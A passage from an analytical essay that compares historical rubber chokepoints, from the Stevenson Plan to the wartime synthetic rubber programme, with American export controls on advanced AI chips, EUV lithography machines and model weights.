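This history offers little comfort to anyone guarding a chokepoint. Botanists in Asia had already finished the slow botanical work by the time the price of rubber rose. Brazil lost its lead less than ten years after large-scale planting began, and its sales showed little sign of the coming loss until the last few of those years.

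### The Stevenson Plan, 1922 to 1928

The British and Dutch colonies now had a much tighter chokepoint than Brazil's had been. By 1925 British and Dutch interests controlled 97 percent of the world's rubber production, according to an American article from that year retold in Sunday Magazine. The United States was the largest buyer and grew almost none.

Britain tried to use this position by restricting rubber exports from its colonies under the Stevenson Plan to raise the price. The American article put the country's bill for crude rubber at $175 million in 1924 and forecast $425 million for 1925. Most of that increase must have come from the price, since American drivers would not need twice as many tyres as the year before.

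The Dutch stayed outside the plan, so their growers could sell as much as they liked while British restraint kept the price up. Britain abandoned the plan in 1928, after six years. This appears to support Ji, since high prices attracted competitors and the plan broke down.

But the competitors who benefited were mostly in the same region. Although buyers looked elsewhere, plantations outside the Far East supplied only about 5 percent of American crude rubber imports by the start of the Second World War, according to American Affairs. In the 1930s producers formed a second cartel, this time including the Dutch, that covered 98 percent of world production. Britain had failed to control the price alone, but the world still depended on Southeast Asia for its rubber.

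Falling prices helped preserve that dependence. Guayule, a shrub from the dry country of Mexico and the American Southwest, also yields rubber, and in 1910 it provided the raw material for almost a fifth of American rubber goods. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, toured the guayule fields and warned that a war could cut off the Asian supply. He proposed that the government subsidise 400,000 acres of guayule, enough for about 71,400 long tons of rubber a year, or roughly an eighth of what the country used in 1939. The Depression made imported rubber very cheap, and officials forgot his report. Cheap supply can protect a chokepoint better than secrecy does, because it leaves buyers with no commercial reason to pay for an alternative.

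### The shortage of 1942

Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled nearly all of Southeast Asia's rubber plantations. The United States lost 97 percent of its natural rubber supply by Field's calculation, or more than 92 percent according to Not Even Past, a history site.

American rubber stocks peaked that April at 634,152 long tons, less than ten months' use at the 1941 rate. Field blames this largely on Jesse Jones, who ran the federal lending agencies and did not want to overpay for rubber the country might never need. The government had to impose a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and ration petrol to make tyres last, even though petrol was plentiful.

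The US government also turned to wild rubber from Latin America. Officials had forecast that the region would supply 120,000 long tons in 1944, but it supplied 32,800, under 5 percent of American consumption. Firestone's Liberian estate never supplied more than about 2 percent of American consumption.

### How fast a substitute arrived

The German chemical company IG Farben had developed a usable synthetic rubber, Buna S, in 1929, and Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American patents. Buna S is made from butadiene and styrene. Factories already made styrene commercially, but nobody in the United States produced butadiene in quantity. Standard had a plan for a synthetic industry by November 1940. Jones cancelled it in February 1941, then let a smaller version go ahead in May. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, construction had not begun on any butadiene plant.

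In January 1942 the War Production Board set a target of 400,000 long tons of synthetic rubber a year, and by April it had doubled that. The first butadiene plants opened in 1943. Most of the planned capacity relied on an untested way of making butadiene from petroleum, and the petroleum plants ran late. Three plants that used industrial alcohol produced about three-quarters of all the butadiene made up to June 1944.

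According to American Affairs, US synthetic rubber production rose from 230 tons in 1941 to 770,000 in 1944 and was on course to exceed a million tons a year by the end of the war. Field gives a total of about 1.34 million long tons for the whole war, somewhat less than those annual figures imply. By either count, the United States built a major industry in little more than two years. In an argument about China's hold on rare earths, War on the Rocks cites the programme as evidence that investment can move rapidly under extreme pressure.

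The speed is good evidence that a chokepoint can erode quickly when someone uses it to cut off supply. The motive was very strong, the chemistry was already thirteen years old, and a factory can be built in less than the seven years a rubber tree takes to mature. In peacetime the same chemistry had made almost no difference. Synthetic rubber met less than 1 percent of American demand in 1941 because natural rubber was cheaper and better.

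But the shortage did great damage before the factories were ready. In 1943 the factories produced less than half of the 400,000 tons the government had promised. Field argues that the lack of rubber probably made an invasion of France impossible that year, though he accepts that landing craft were also in short supply. Holding a chokepoint for only two years could still have changed the course of the war.

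The synthetic programme relieved the rubber shortage without ending it. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural for almost every product and could not use it at all in aircraft tyres. Stocks of natural rubber fell to 93,650 long tons at the end of 1944, while synthetic rubber piled up unused. The War Production Board expected natural rubber to run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan. Controls on natural rubber outlasted the war. Field is less impressed by the programme than American Affairs, which calls it a triumph of industrial policy, or the Foundation for American Innovation's *Flexibility and Failure* (2025), which credits it with saving the country from defeat.

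Field thinks stockpiling would have been better insurance. He estimates that buying and storing enough natural rubber to replace all the wartime synthetic rubber would have cost about $780 million, compared with roughly $2.16 billion to build and run the factories. The estimate assumes that Asian growers would have sold another 1.34 million tons at or below 20 cents a pound. They had spare capacity, but Jones feared that heavy buying would make them hold out for higher prices. Stored rubber also deteriorates after three to five years, so the government would have had to time its purchases well. Even at twice Field's estimate, stockpiling would still have been cheaper.

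Within a few decades synthetic rubber supplied most of the world's demand. Natural rubber is still used where heat builds up, as in tyres for aircraft and heavy lorries. Most of it still comes from Southeast Asia, with Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam producing more than 60 percent. Britain and the Netherlands lost control of the plantations when their empires ended, but the trees remained in the region. In a 2024 report to the Department of Homeland Security, which Field cites, the MITRE Corporation warned that the United States was still vulnerable to losing this supply and suggested a national stockpile.

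## How far the comparison fits advanced chips and AI models

The United States and its allies hold the chokepoint in advanced computing. Unlike Brazil in 1876, Washington has spent years using export controls to keep its technology from a rival.

### What the United States and its allies control

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and of the equipment for making such chips. It has widened the rules several times since. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, one update added 140 firms and other bodies to a trade blacklist and rewarded allies, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopted similar controls. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of machines for EUV lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The United States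 has blocked their export to China since 2019, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*

The United States has also loosened some rules. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Since January 2026 officials have reviewed applications case by case, and the government has charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States from Taiwan. In July a senior official told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family products to China in the quarter to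 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping them.

Two days later a stricter rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. The limit equals roughly 760 H200s. Exporters also need licences for most shipments to five countries from which chips might leak to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The summary lists no repeal of the H200 policy, so the government apparently still allows the sales that Nvidia has stopped making.

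Controls on AI models themselves have been brief. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic considered too minor to justify a recall. The company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and access returned the next day. A separate rule of January 2025 would have controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it, and the November 2026 rule removed the category for weights.

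### Copying a model and copying a machine

Model weights are easier to carry off than Hevea seeds were. A copy is exact, does not spoil on the way, and lets whoever has it run the model. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Some developers, including several leading Chinese ones, publish their weights for anyone to download.

A rival that cannot get a stronger AI model's weights can try distillation, which means asking that model a great many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This requires only a customer's access. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. Anthropic's experience in June suggests that it is hard to shut out foreign users without shutting out everyone else.

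American developers have a short lead over freely downloadable models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that American companies have not released, and neither estimate measures how much of the catching up came from distillation. Still, a control on one model's weights would protect capabilities that competitors could probably match within a year.

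A stolen Hevea seed grows into a tree that produces more seed. A stolen model is less useful in this respect because, although it can answer questions and help with research, running each copy and training a successor both require chips. Chip controls therefore limit what a country can do with the models it copies, much as a shortage of hot, wet land would have limited what Britain could do with Wickham's seeds.

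An EUV machine is at the other extreme. Inside it, a laser vaporises droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the hot gas gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely smooth mirrors. Only the German company Zeiss can make these mirrors, according to the economics writer Noah Smith in an article republished by Asia Times. ASML also depends on thousands of other suppliers, and on engineers whose know-how no blueprint fully records. An engineer who obtained an EUV machine would therefore still be a long way from building another, whereas a planter with seeds could grow rubber without knowing how the tree made latex.

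Tacit knowledge can move when people do. Robert Fortune brought tea-makers out of China along with his plants, and China has recruited former ASML engineers. Chinese chipmakers have also found a partial substitute for EUV. They use older deep-ultraviolet machines to print each layer of a chip in several passes, which produces finer patterns than one pass allows. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes one result, a Huawei phone that surprised Washington in September 2023. Its 7-nanometre processor, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, was well beyond the 14 to 16 nanometres at which the controls were supposed to hold China. The Economist notes that the method costs more and causes more errors than EUV, although some American experts think it could still give China millions of advanced chips.

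### How long the controls need to last

Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The team had used parts from older ASML machines and was struggling to reproduce the optics. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

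In July 2026 The Economist found most industry experts more sceptical still. They thought China might need a decade to get a fully functional machine, though they conceded it was moving faster than they had expected. ASML's history supports their caution. It shipped its first EUV research machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not begin mass production with EUV until about 2019. At that pace, a 2025 prototype would lead to mass production in about 2038, though a follower can go faster because it knows the method works and can hire people who have done it.

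| Chokepoint | Starting point | How long it held, or has held so far |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's lead in rubber | Wickham's landing, 1876 | 37 years |
| Asian natural rubber, cut off by Japan | Fall of Singapore, 1942 | About two years until the United States made a substitute in bulk |
| EUV machines | American block, 2019 | Seven years; forecasts of a working Chinese machine run from 2028 to about 2036 |
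| Advanced AI chips | American controls, October 2022 | Four years; full-scale Chinese production still small |

Rubber's 37 years are a poor forecast for chips, because China has none of the doubts that held planters back. The record of CoCom is a better guide. The United States and its allies used this committee to restrict technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of CoCom, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain had directed the Pentagon's export control effort, so he was not a neutral source. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

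Whether a few years are enough depends largely on when AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between countries. If that happens in 2029, China would still be years from its own EUV machine by the experts' estimate, and even if it met its 2028 target, it would have had little time to build more machines and install them in factories. The United States would have had far more computing power during the years that mattered most. If it happens in 2045, China will probably have had EUV for years, American companies will have lost two decades of sales, and China's chipmakers will have developed in a protected market.

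People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have more reason to support strict controls now, while those who expect it later have more reason to worry about what the controls encourage. But AI good enough to matter might help Chinese engineers solve the remaining problems with EUV in less than the decade experts expect. Also, a large lead in chips has so far produced a lead of only months in published models. Defenders of controls can answer that benchmark scores measure how good one model is, not how many copies a country can run.

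A delay can also be valuable without any sudden advance in AI. Smith argues that keeping China behind for another five or ten years would help deter a war over Taiwan, and that China's leadership or ambitions might change in that time. The wartime rubber shortage suggests that even a short delay can matter.

### Does denial speed up substitution?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that export controls help Chinese competitors win customers. In April he said conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had a commercial interest, but others who don't sell chips make the same argument.

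In *H200*, Lewis lists American controls that created foreign rivals. The United States blocked exports of satellites and their components to China, including American parts in European satellites. In response, the European Union funded European component makers, and foreign manufacturers advertised their products as free of American controls. Turkey built a successful drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones. American software companies lost ground abroad until the government relaxed its limits on encryption in 1999. Lewis expects chip controls to leave China with stronger AI and chip industries.

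Lewis's list, like Ji's list of broken monopolies, consists mostly of failures. Lewis acknowledges a few successes, such as the controls on components for military jet engines, where the United States protected the know-how as well as the product. That exception is important here because EUV lithography is more like a jet engine than like encryption software, which a competent foreign team can write for itself.

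*Hard Then, Harder Now* gives a different reason for doubt. The Soviet Union got a lot of Western technology despite CoCom, through smuggling, espionage and purchases in third countries, but its economy was bad at putting the technology to use. Chinese companies are good at this. The paper's example is Huawei, which American sanctions were supposed to cripple but which came back arguably stronger, with its own operating system. If much of CoCom's apparent success was due to Soviet inefficiency, the same controls should achieve less against China.

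The case that the controls are working rests on how few advanced chips China makes. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that Smith quotes, estimated China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and forecast 1 to 2 percent for 2026. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. The institute calculated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The institute supports the controls, and its range is wide, but China would still be far behind even if it made several times as many chips as forecast.

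Chinese chips have nevertheless gained much of their home market. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that they were cornering it. They could do so despite low output because Beijing has kept foreign chips out. Its import licences forced Chinese companies to leave most of their H200 allowances outside the mainland. Reuters reported in November that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting approval. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since $2.4 billion for that many chips would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. Whatever the correct number, China was turning away chips that its own companies wanted.

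That counts against Huang's argument. If selling chips to China kept it dependent, Beijing should have welcomed the H200 or at least let companies buy what they liked. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security analyst whom Smith also quotes, predicted instead that China would take Nvidia's chips while it needed them and limit imports to guarantee demand for Huawei's. Lewis could reply that earlier American controls convinced Beijing to seek independence in the first place, and he traces some of China's investment to the limits of the 1990s. Those controls probably did strengthen China's determination, but renewed sales are unlikely to weaken it now.

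Cheap imports also would not protect the American chokepoint as they once protected Asian rubber. China's government is already subsidising a domestic alternative, at far greater expense than the guayule subsidies Eisenhower proposed without success.

### Smuggling, allies and retaliation

An EUV machine is much easier to guard than a seed. ASML says it knows the location of all 340 machines it has made, including 26 that customers have retired, and that it monitors them online. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told the company in 2026 that one might have reached China, but he has published no evidence. The Economist found that many experts thought this very unlikely, though some believed components could have got there through suppliers or other third parties.

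Chips are small and numerous, and some get past export controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes Chinese companies that bought banned chips through intermediaries, and one, iFlyTek, that rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties. Renting is harder to stop because the chip never enters China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" around the controls. The November 2026 rule is meant to close that path, and gives data centres that already provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power 90 days to get a licence. The Institute for Progress's largest estimates of the American lead assume no smuggling, so the real lead must be smaller.

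Export controls also depend on whether officials want to enforce them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The same administration later issued the rule on remote access. A company deciding whether to build its own chips cannot rely on either policy lasting.

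The allies also disagree about how far to go. ASML earned about a third of its 2025 revenue from sales to China connected with its older machines. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban those sales, stop ASML from servicing machines already in China, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching restrictions. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objects that each country should judge such risks for itself. His government also sees a contradiction in Washington demanding this while selling China H200s, which manufacturers can make only with recent EUV machines. Dutch rubber growers once profited by staying outside Britain's Stevenson Plan, but ASML has less freedom to stay outside American controls, because American law can apply to foreign products that rely on American technology.

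China can retaliate with chokepoints of its own. When the United States tightened its chip export rules in December 2024, China restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, which badly disrupted European and Japanese carmakers. China has since given itself powers to punish foreign companies that comply with American controls.

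China's strongest source of leverage is rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. It refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025, after the United States had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, China announced sweeping licence requirements for rare earths. Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, and each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year, so China got an American export control suspended without copying or smuggling chips.
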